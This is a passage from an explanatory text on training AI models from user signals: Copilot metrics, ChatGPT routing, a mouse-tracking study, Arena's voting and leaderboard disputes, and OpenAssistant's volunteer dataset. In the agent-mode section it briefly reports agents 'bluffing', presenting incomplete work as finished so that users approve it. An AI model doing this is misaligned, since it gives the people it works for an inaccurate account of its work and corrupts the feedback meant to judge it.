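Microsoft, which owns GitHub, uses the same kinds of action to help choose between finished versions of a model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a November report by two of its teams, describes this model, which suggests code as the programmer types. Its training reward is a pass or fail from another language model, which checks, for example, whether a suggestion is correct, necessary and in line with what the programmer seems to be doing.

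The teams follow several measures because each one can mislead.

| Measure | What it counts for each user |
|---|---|
| Accepted | Suggestions the user accepted |
| Dismissed | Suggestions the user explicitly rejected |
| Ignored | Suggestions the user neither accepted nor rejected |
| Retained characters | Accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds or 5 minutes |
| Recurring engagement | Whether the user accepted suggestions on at least two different days |

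A model that shows more suggestions may get more acceptances but also interrupt people more often. One that writes shorter suggestions responds faster but may contribute less code. The teams therefore released a model only if it achieved its intended improvement without a statistically significant decline in any of their safeguard measures, and only if hands-on testing found no serious faults. Most of their A/B tests ran for at least a week, whereas Cursor's training updates take hours.

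The teams also use recorded actions to test a new model before any user sees it. They collected equal numbers of situations in which programmers had accepted a suggestion, rejected one or received none. A language model judges the new model's suggestions, taking into account what the programmer did last time. The test also counts how often the new model suggests nothing, which is probably good where the programmer had rejected the old suggestion and bad where the programmer had accepted it.

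One experiment shows why dismissals are a poor measure of the model alone. The teams kept the same model and changed only the editor, so that suggestions a user had ignored would not reappear. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4%. A training reward that counted dismissals would have penalized the model for something the editor did.

The final model also had about 10% fewer dismissals than the system it replaced, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing many measures. The estimates for retained characters were slightly negative and also not significant. The model may have only shown people fewer bad suggestions, or it may also have given them slightly less code that they found useful.

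### When users switch models

Outside coding, OpenAI has made the clearest statement about rewards from user behaviour. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists three signals for continuously training the router: when users switch models, how often they prefer particular responses, and measured correctness.

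If the router sends the tenant's question about withholding rent to the fast model, and the tenant then switches to the reasoning model and asks again, the router probably underestimated how hard the question was. This signal applies only to the choice of model, so it can't be used to train either model to write a better answer. OpenAI did not explain how it weighs the three signals or how it measures correctness.

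Correctness matters here because users may switch models out of impatience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster to mean better, while with AI faster often means worse. A user who leaves the reasoning model for the fast one may be avoiding a wait and never notice that the faster answer was worse. A router trained only on switching could learn to favor speed over accuracy.

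In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing users of its free plan and its cheap Go plan to reasoning models. Their requests went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model of the time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. For most ChatGPT users, this default replaced whatever the router had learned from their behaviour.

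### Mouse movements and gaze

People move the mouse and scroll as they read an answer in a browser. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these movements reveal a preference. The researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. After quality checks, the dataset contained 1,336 questions from 59 workers. For 695 of the questions, the worker saw answers from two different models side by side and chose one. About ten times a second, software recorded the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking.

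The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the workers' choices. It used the answers' lengths and measurements such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they got, but not the text. People tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. The random forest predicted 64% of choices correctly, compared with 55% for a reward model that used only the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used the text but was not trained on the workers' choices, got 53%, and guessing would give about 50%.

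The answers came from capable models on subjects the workers didn't know well, so few contained errors the workers would have noticed. This may explain why the text alone predicted so little. The 64% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the examples later used to test the model. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61%.

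They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Correct predictions of the worker's choice | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' stated choices | Not applicable | 0.11 |
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and answer length | 61% | 0.11 |
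| Mouse and answer length | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse, gaze and answer length | 64% | 0.19 |

The large gain of 0.35 came from the mouse data without the gaze data, although the two together predicted choices slightly better. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse result stands out and the others are hard to tell apart. Chang and colleagues suspect that the noisy webcam estimates of gaze hurt training on longer answers. On those answers, the mouse follows the eyes more closely because people have to scroll.

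The models learned more from predictions of the workers' choices than from the choices themselves, which may be partly due to the training method. The random forest gave a confidence level with each prediction, and the researchers weighted the most confident predictions more heavily. The stated choices had no confidence levels, so the researchers trained on them with a simpler method.

All the workers were paid, knew the software was recording them, and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate every answer before asking the next question. The study therefore tests whether mouse movements contain a signal, but not whether a company could collect a usable one from unpaid users, who can skim an answer without moving the mouse.

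Unlike an ordinary reward model, the random forest needs the reader's movements as input, so it can't score an answer that nobody has read. To continue training, a developer would have to show each new round of answers to people, as Cursor does. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track users' mouse or eye movements without consent.

### What an action leaves out

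Accepted code may be wrong, and a programmer may not find the bug until a month later, long after Microsoft's five-minute check. Keeping code is better evidence than accepting it, but it shows only that nobody has removed the code yet. During work on the new Copilot model, testers found that it sometimes wrote the right code in the wrong place, for example putting a new password field before the email field instead of after it. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, neither the existing benchmarks nor the A/B tests had detected this problem. The teams added a small set of test cases for such faults.

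A programmer may also reject correct code because they are in the middle of another thought or prefer to write the line themselves. A reward like Tab's treats this as a failure, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid interruptions but misleading as a measure of whether the code was correct. The record also leaves out suggestions the model didn't show. Once a model has learned to show nothing in a certain situation, it gets no more evidence about whether people would accept its help there, unless it still occasionally makes a suggestion at random.

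Silence is harder to interpret. Someone who closes the chat after reading the landlord letter may have sent it or given up and phoned. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, includes cautious rules for such cases. A user who builds on the assistant's work, for instance by calling a function it wrote, counts as satisfied. A user who merely moves on to something else counts as neutral, as in the labelling by Peng's team. Under the paper's rules, an "okay" that only marks the transition also counts as neutral. Such rules remove many false positives, but they also leave most satisfied users out of the data, since few of them do anything that refers to the answer.

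Chat gives a developer less information about outcomes than code does. Cursor can look at a file again later, but when a tenant copies a chatbot's letter about broken heating into an email, the chatbot's developer doesn't see what happens next. The log would show the same click on "copy" whether the landlord repaired the heating that day or started eviction proceedings.

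## Votes between two anonymous models

A vote is easier to interpret than a click on "copy" because the voter has seen two answers to the same request and chosen one. Arena is the largest public source of such votes. Researchers at UC Berkeley started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and turned it into a company, LMArena, in April 2025. The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

### One battle from prompt to ranking

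Suppose the tenant uses Arena's battle mode to ask for a message to the landlord. Arena picks two models, sends both the request, and shows their answers side by side without names. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least one of the two to be already available to the public. The other may be an unreleased model with a codename. Public models normally have equal chances of selection, but Arena can show new and leading ones more often.

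The user votes for one of the answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Arena then reveals the models' names. It leaves later votes out of its rankings, since people who know the names may simply choose a favourite company.

Next, Arena decides whether to keep the vote. The filters in the table come from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

| Filter | What Arena removes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
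| Repeated prompts | Surplus copies of the most common prompts (the top 0.5%) | About 10% |
| Identity leaks | Conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering | Under 4% |
| Anomalous voters | Votes from users whose voting pattern looks arbitrary | Not published |
| Wrong arena | Requests for images in the text and vision rankings | Not published |
| Same model twice | Battles in which a model met itself | Very few |

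Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes. It gives less weight to votes from match-ups that appear often, so that a model's score doesn't depend on how often the site shows it. The scores use the same scale as chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points. The runner-up had 1,520 and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. Leaving ties aside, these scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon would win 51% of votes against the runner-up and 55% against the fifteenth-place model.

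Differences this small take many votes to measure. Arena lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes. With 1,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, the margin of error is about 22 points either way. It falls to about 7 points with 10,000 votes and about 3 with 40,000. Arena's weighting widens these margins somewhat. Arena therefore publishes a confidence interval for each score and treats models whose intervals overlap as tied.

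### From thousands of votes to 82 million

Arena published its first ranking in May 2023, and an early public dataset contained about 33,000 votes. LMArena gives its own later totals in *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which it has since replaced, and *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025). Zhang (2026) gives a figure for September 2025 in *LMArena*, a profile for an investment research firm. The largest count comes from Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*.

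| Date | Votes |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | About 240,000 |
| Undated, probably spring 2024 | Over 800,000 |
| April 2025 | Over 3 million |
| September 2025 | Over 3.5 million |
| June 2026 | Over 82 million |

Angelopoulos also claims more than 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. By these figures, visitors cast about one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

The total rose more than twentyfold in the last nine months of the table, which is hard to explain by growth alone. Angelopoulos did not say what counted as a vote. The 2025 totals may have covered only votes that Arena could use in its rankings, while the 2026 total may include every vote on the site. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), a news story from the same week, reports only "more than 10 million" comparisons, which is either a narrower count or a confusion with the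 number of visitors.

Far fewer votes count towards any one ranking. For its text ranking, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 22 November, about 11% of the total that Angelopoulos had claimed five months earlier. One reason is that Arena keeps separate rankings for text, web development, search, images, video and other tasks. It also excludes votes from its "side by side" mode, in which visitors choose two models by name, though it collects them for research. Its filters remove further votes from the rankings.

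The 9.2 million votes cover 427 models. Each vote involves two models, so the average is about 43,000 votes per model. There are 90,951 possible pairs of models, which averages roughly 100 votes per pair, though many pairs were never compared because the older model was retired before the newer one arrived. Rankings for particular subjects have fewer votes. Arena (2026) separately counts 3,086,586 votes on prompts about software and IT, a third of the text total. When Arena began a ranking for expert-level questions in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified.

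Some newer votes come from people who didn't ask for a battle. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models. It began counting votes from these battles in May. The battles tend to involve longer and harder requests. Arena discards battles in which the visitor skips the vote, so the remaining votes come from people who had a clear preference and were willing to interrupt their work to express it.

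### Who gets the data

By April 2025, Arena had released 1.5 million prompts and 200,000 votes for research. A later release, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, contains 128,287 comparisons among 53 models, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the data if they credit the source. Researchers have also had access to a file of about 1.9 million results without the prompts, which is enough to recompute a ranking but not to train a chatbot.

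Under the old policy, the company promised that from July 2025 it would publish all the votes behind the public ranking, with the models' names. In the September 2025 and April 2026 versions, it promises only a fraction of the data. In April 2026 Arena released the full history of its rankings, so outsiders can see how the scores changed but can't check them against the votes.

Arena gives model companies more data. In 2025, a company could ask for up to 20% of the data involving its own model, including the votes, though Arena might hide the opposing model's name. The current policy sets no percentage. Under it, Arena shares conversation data with companies when it tests their unreleased models, after removing personal details.

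A company that runs its own model also receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. If Arena picks one of Google's models to write to the landlord, Google receives the tenant's message whether or not the tenant votes.

Since September 2025, Arena has also sold a service called AI Evaluations, through which companies learn how Arena's visitors respond to their models. According to The Next Web, annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) was $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million in June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the revenue isn't guaranteed to continue. Angelopoulos said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which sell the work of paid annotators.

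In return for voting, Arena's users get free access to models, some of them expensive or unreleased. Zhang lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among Arena's main customers. Arena also ranks these companies' models, so its rules on testing and data have commercial consequences.

### How far voters can be trusted

In the 2024 paper that introduced Arena, Chiang and colleagues compared users' votes with experts' judgments on a sample of battles. The experts did not know the models' names and looked up facts where necessary. Voters agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time, nearly as often as pairs of experts agreed with each other (79% to 90%).

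That was an easier test than voters face now, because the sampled battles paired GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model of its day, with much weaker models. Today's leading models win between 50% and 55% of their votes against each other, and their mistakes are harder to notice. No comparable check on recent models appears to be public.

In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines human preference with the factual accuracy of the answers, which suggests that voters don't reliably catch false statements.

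**Who the voters are.** Arena's voters are self-selected, and Arena doesn't publish their ages, jobs or countries. Their prompts give some idea of who they are. A third of text votes concern software, and the early dataset of 33,000 comparisons had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and Russian alone reached 16% in December 2024. A company whose customers are mostly French lawyers would learn little about them from these votes. Other operators, including the French government and vendors with paid panels, have copied the format to reach different people.

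The voter is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt. Arena's video ranking was an exception for a time because it ran on the chat service Discord, where other members could vote on the same pair of videos. Arena also kept a separate ranking based only on prompt authors' votes. Comparing the two rankings could have helped test Schulman's concern that people shouldn't judge the answers to their own prompts. Arena closed the separate ranking in March 2026, when it limited voting to prompt authors.

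**Style and length.** Voters tend to like longer answers and tidy formatting, with headings, bold text and lists. A model can therefore gain votes by writing more without being more helpful. Arena's correction, which it calls style control, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log(odds that A beats B) = a − b + c × (difference in style)

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. The difference in style covers measurable features such as length and number of headings, and c estimates how much those features influence voters. The computer estimates a, b and c together from the recorded votes, including battles in which the model that usually writes less wrote more.

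In a made-up example, model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, which gives log-odds of 0.41 and a lead of about 70 points. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of the log-odds, 0.11 remains, and the lead shrinks to about 18 points, equivalent to winning 53% of battles.

The correction can overshoot, since some answers are longer because they contain something useful. It also misses anything that Arena doesn't measure, such as warmth and flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Arena voters strongly favoured agreement even when the user had made an invalid moral claim. The effects of style also vary from task to task. In August 2025, Arena left the correction out of its search ranking because style affected those votes differently.

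Arena also added terms to its formula for two other biases, which appeared in the battles it inserted into direct chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured a model from the same company as the one they had been talking to, perhaps because its style was familiar.

Anyone can vote, so a company's staff or admirers could try to promote its model. They would first have to identify its answer, either by asking the models who they are or by recognizing its style. The identity filter is meant to catch people who ask, but recognizing a model's style leaves no such trace.

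A person could also vote many times from different accounts. The old policy described this risk and plans for statistical checks and logins. Arena added the filter for anomalous voters in September 2025 but doesn't publish its rules, presumably to avoid helping cheaters. Like the filter on BlenderBot's ratings, this one may miss partisans who vote honestly most of the time. They have the most influence on new models, which have few votes.

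### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Companies can influence the rankings without voting. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing how rarely one of Cohere's open models appeared in battles. Other researchers came from universities, including Princeton and Stanford.

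LMArena responded in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The table lists the main charges alongside the company's replies and later policy changes.

| Charge | Arena's reply in 2025 | What changed later |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best score | Any company may do so if there is capacity, and the policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 | The policy now explicitly allows several variants, but sets no fixed limit and doesn't require companies to publish every score |
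| Picking the best of many scores inflates it | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades as new votes arrive | Since September 2025, a "preliminary" label stays on the score until enough people have voted after the release |
| Large companies get most of the data | Open models took part in 40.9% of battles, and visitors want to see the best models | Selection is "typically uniform", with exceptions for new and leading models |
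| 205 of 243 public models had dropped out of battles without notice | Arena would mark retired models more clearly | A public list of retired models, since June 2025 |
| Training on Arena data sharply improves results on ArenaHard | ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, not Arena itself | None |

In its reply on private testing, LMArena partly conceded the point. It promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every company could test several variants, so the existing policy evidently didn't. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, which suggests that some participants didn't know the option existed. LMArena countered that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, including vision models, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Cohere had submitted at least four of the nine as part of Singh and colleagues' study.

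Singh and colleagues identified 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google in a sample of battles they collected between January and March 2025. Including the vision arena, Meta's total was 43. Meta was preparing to release Llama 4 at the time. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the model it then made public entered the ranking in second place.

That entry was not the model people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customized "to optimize for human preference". Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version, Llama 4 Maverick, to the leaderboard. In November 2026 that version ranked 260th of 427, while GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, among its rivals at launch, ranked 96th and 101st. Changes in the votes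 and methods since launch may explain part of the gap, but voters clearly responded very differently to the two Llama models.

Under the current policy, a company that puts an unreleased model on the public ranking has to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it doesn't, Arena removes the entry.

A company that tests many model variants and publishes the one with the highest score gains partly through luck, because even identical models get different scores when they face different voters and opponents. The table estimates the average gain from luck alone, assuming identical variants and opponents of equal strength.

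| Variants tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes is close to the corresponding 14 points here. Arena is also right that the bonus from luck shrinks as votes accumulate. It would halve if the published variant collected another 3,000 votes and Arena pooled them with the first 3,000. But a model attracts the most attention in its first days, when the bonus is largest, and 11 points make a difference of several places near the top of the ranking.

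Singh and colleagues estimated much larger gains by simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the gain depends on the spread of the simulated variants' scores, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because a gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of about 27 points, well above the 11 points that voting noise produces with 1,000 votes.

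The researchers also ran a real test in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, under different codenames. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. LMArena correctly called the difference statistical noise, but Singh and colleagues were concerned that a company with a choice of two such scores would publish the higher one.

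They then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered releasing. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

When variants really differ, the gain from testing several of them doesn't fade with more votes. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help a company find its best model. In a statement reported by The Decoder, it said it was positive if testing and data help models fit the preferences of millions of people. But if Arena's voters and the company's customers want different things, repeated testing selects the variant that suits the voters, and another one might have served the customers better.

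Singh and colleagues used the share of battles each company's models took part in to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received another 8.9%. These total 38.6%, close to Arena's own figure of 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues and Arena therefore roughly agree on how the data was divided, but disagree about whether the division is fair.

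The imbalance came partly from how often Arena showed each model. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of all battles, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Private testing also contributed. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

Arena's weighting keeps a popular match-up from dominating the scores, but a company whose model appears ten times as often still receives ten times as many prompts.

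Singh and colleagues also argued that removing models can distort the ranking of those that remain. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a model's strength stays the same, but Arena's visitors have gradually asked more questions about mathematics and code and written more in other languages. The researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task. One model did poorly on the first kind and well on the second. When they retired it before the second kind became common, its old defeats stayed in the record, and the order of all four models changed. Because the simulation is simple, it shows that the problem can occur but not how much it has affected Arena.

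### What Arena data teaches a model

Arena's prompts repeat often enough that a company with one month's prompts has some of the next month's and a good idea of the others. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January. These repeats weaken a common defense of Arena, that companies should find it hard to train for the test because users ask new questions every day.

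To measure the advantage, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model that had only been pre-trained, varying only the share of fine-tuning data that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's users wrote and Arena published, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

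| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% gain reported in the paper's abstract. The best copy only matched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and it scored slightly lower on MMLU than the copy without Arena data.

LMArena objects that no human voted in this experiment, so the 112% does not directly measure Arena scores. But ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, so developers use it to predict how a model will do there. The AI judge is still a weakness. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models used as judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. If the Arena samples included answers from OpenAI's models, GPT-4o may have favoured a copy that had learned to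 imitate them.

The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it measures the value of Arena's conversations more than the value of its votes. MMLU alone can't rule out a wider benefit from the training, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model has become better at tasks like writing a letter to a landlord.

Arena has published a more direct test of training on votes, using image models. In October 2026 it reported on a method that combines a reward based on five million Arena votes with a reward based on written criteria. The method moved FLUX.2-dev, a model with public parameters, to second place in Arena's live ranking of image generators. Real people cast the votes in that ranking, so the result is better evidence than ArenaHard that training on votes can make a model more popular, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the votes rather than the criteria.

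The training data and the judgments of the result also came from the same kind of voters on the same site. In both experiments, a model trained on Arena data became better at what Arena measures. A company whose users write prompts like Arena's and share its voters' tastes could expect a similar gain in its own product. Other companies would have to check with their own users, because a higher Arena score is weak evidence that those users will be happier.

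### Agent mode: corrections and confirmed success

Comparing two answers becomes impractical when a model works for half an hour and delivers a spreadsheet. In 2026 Arena added an agent mode, in which a model can search the web, run commands and write files. In the ranking that Arena (2026) launched for this mode in June, a visitor works with one agent at a time instead of voting between two, and Arena infers the quality of the agent's work from what happens. Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week, and the largest group, 17.5%, involved writing code.

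Arena combined five measures in its first version.

| Measure | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The last time the user pressed "approve" or "disapprove" during a task |
| Praise against complaints | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the agent fixes a mistake after the user corrects it |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needs to recover from its own error in a command-line tool |
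| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist |

Users give explicit feedback only through the buttons. Arena infers the second and third measures from their messages, and the last two come from the software's records and involve no human judgment.

Without a second answer to compare, Arena needs another way to tell a good model from an easy task. It assigns the model to each session at random and calculates

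effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across all models

In a made-up example, if users confirm success in 62% of tasks with one model and 55% across all models, that model's effect is +7 points. Random assignment gives each model similar users and tasks on average. Arena weights recent sessions more heavily, calculates the effect separately for each measure, and averages the results.

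Arena soon had to revise the definitions. Its steerability measure at first counted only what happened after a user corrected an agent. Suppose one agent makes 40 mistakes in 100 replies and repairs 36 of them, while another makes 5 and repairs 4. The first would have scored 90% and the second 80%, although the second had served its users better. Since September 2026, the measure has covered every reply that Arena can judge, so an agent also gets credit for being right the first time. In October, Arena changed its measure of command errors because it had given no credit to agents that made no errors. Arena revised its measures again in November.

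Praise and approval have the same weaknesses here as thumbs ratings in an A/B test. Arena also found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, which it calls bluffing. A user who doesn't notice may press "approve", and the ranking will count the task as a success.

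## Datasets written and rated by volunteers

OpenAssistant's volunteers came to build a dataset, unlike most of Arena's visitors, who come to use the models and vote as a by-product. The project began collecting messages in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, because its founders wanted an open alternative that anyone could train and study. According to Kilcher and colleagues, more than 13,500 volunteers had completed over 625,000 tasks by the first release in April 2023, an average of about 46 each. The release contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which language models wrote 8,576 and people wrote the rest.

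### How a conversation tree grows

Volunteers wrote both sides of OpenAssistant's conversations, with one playing the user and others playing the chatbot. The website divided the work into small tasks, so someone who left after ten minutes had still contributed something usable.

| Task | What the volunteer does | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Write a prompt | Opens a conversation as a user would | 1 |
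| Label a prompt | Flags spam and broken rules, rates quality | 3 |
| Write a reply | Answers as the assistant, or writes the user's next message | 2 for each user message, 1 for each assistant message |
| Label a reply | Makes the same checks as for a prompt | 3 |
| Rank replies | Puts the assistant's answers in order of preference | 3 |

Suppose a volunteer writes a prompt as the tenant, asking for a message to the landlord. If the first three reviewers accept the prompt, it enters a lottery, since far more people want to write prompts than the project can use. If it wins, two volunteers each write an answer, and other volunteers check and rank the answers. Someone playing the tenant then writes a follow-up to each answer, and two more people reply to each follow-up.

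The result is a conversation tree, which starts with one prompt and branches at each new reply. Any path down from the opening prompt is a conversation that makes sense on its own. The target size was nine messages, made up of the opening prompt, two answers, two follow-ups and four further answers. With these settings, which changed over time, one tree takes about 45 tasks, of which 9 are writing, 27 are labelling and 9 are ranking.

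A developer can use the highest-ranked answers for supervised fine-tuning and turn the rankings into preference pairs for a reward model. K ranked answers to one message yield K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so two answers give one pair and four would give six. The nine-message tree therefore yields six human-written answers but only three preference pairs, which is few for 45 tasks if the developer wants only pairs.

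### Merging conflicting rankings

Kilcher and colleagues told rankers to put accuracy and helpfulness first, to ignore length and their own beliefs, and to rank an answer that admits ignorance below a correct answer and above a wrong one. These rules are more like the instructions given to contracted raters than like Arena voting, where visitors use whatever standard they like.

Rankers still disagreed, so the project merged their rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. The rule compares the answers two at a time, starts with the clearest majority, and accepts each result unless it contradicts those already accepted. Suppose seven people rank three answers. Three choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. A beats B by five to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. The rule accepts the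 first two results, which place A above C, and rejects the third, so the final order is A, B, C.

| Comparison | Votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 to 2 | Accept |
| B over C | 5 to 2 | Accept |
| C over A | 4 to 3 | Skip, because A already ranks above C through B |

The merged order is A, B, C, although a narrow majority preferred C to A. OpenAssistant asked for only three rankings of each answer, and three people can disagree so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. The rule then has no largest majority to start from. With only two answers, no such circle can form, and the rule is a simple majority vote. The merged order also leaves out the size of each majority, so a reward model trained on it treats a 2-to-1 result and a unanimous one alike.

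### Spam, trolls and pasted answers

The site relied mainly on volunteers to screen each other's messages. It automatically removed a message if several people flagged it as spam, and it stopped a whole conversation tree if more than 25 people skipped a reply. Messages with hate speech, sexual content or personal details went to human moderators, who could delete one message or everything a user had written.

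Volunteers earned points for each task, with more for the harder ones, and appeared on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. The site awarded many of the points only after others had judged the work, so volunteers could keep earning points for a good answer and lose points for spam. Moderators had a second leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the complaints against them so that moderators could see whom to check first.

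Some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The project banned people it caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but these are easy to delete. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some of this text probably remains. The guidelines also asked for concise messages, while a progress bar encouraged writers to make them longer.

To check the moderation, the researchers ran toxicity-detection software on 74,781 messages. The 3,422 deleted messages scored higher on average than the others in all of the software's six categories, but the scores were low in both groups. Moderators had also deleted messages with factual errors or bad grammar, as well as harmless replies to deleted messages, none of which such software would detect.

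### Why the counts of trees differ

Counts of OpenAssistant's conversation trees range from about 10,000 to 70,000, depending on what a source includes. Writing a prompt was the most popular task, so most of the trees are single prompts that were never randomly selected to receive replies.

| What the count includes | Trees | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| First release, everything | 66,497 | 161,443 |
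| First release, finished trees | 10,968 | 92,365 |
| First release, finished trees without spam or deleted messages | 10,364 | 88,838 |
| Second release, everything | 70,642 | 208,584 |
| Second release, finished trees without spam or deleted messages | 13,854 | 135,174 |

The third row comes from OpenAssistant's published data files, and the last two from its *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*. Of the 66,497 trees in the first release, 52,159 consist of one unanswered prompt. The European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant* page still lists the preprint's figure of 66,497, but the current abstract gives "over 10,000 complete and fully annotated conversation trees".

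LAION, the organization behind the website, advertised over 600,000 "human-generated data points" when it announced the first release. It probably counted both the 161,443 messages and the 461,292 quality ratings, which add up to about 623,000.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, give the dataset's size as 22,079 prompts, because they kept only English prompts and removed duplicates. They had 55,507 user messages before the language filter, but the trees with replies contain only 39,670. They must have included some unanswered prompts or counted some of the assistant's messages by mistake.

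### Who took part, and in which languages

About 2% of the volunteers (270 people) answered a survey that the project announced on its Discord server. The respondents' median age was 26, and 89% were men. About 40% were contributing to an open-source project for the first time. The survey overrepresents active members and misses those who had already left. Kilcher and colleagues also found that a small number of heavy contributors supplied a large part of the data, so it reflects those contributors' interests and tastes more than other volunteers'.

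The mix of languages reflects where the project was publicized. The founders came from the English-speaking machine-learning community, and English is the most common language in the data. Spanish came second after well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning promoted the site. The table shows a selection from the finished trees of the second release.

| Language | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
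| English | 64,513 | 47.7% |
| Spanish | 28,199 | 20.9% |
| Russian | 13,935 | 10.3% |
| Chinese | 8,615 | 6.4% |
| French | 3,880 | 2.9% |
| Catalan | 1,283 | 0.9% |
| Japanese | 788 | 0.6% |
| Basque | 274 | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 80 | 0.1% |

Catalan has more messages than Japanese and Arabic combined. Hindi has no finished tree at all, and only 14 messages in the whole collection.

### How well the trained models did

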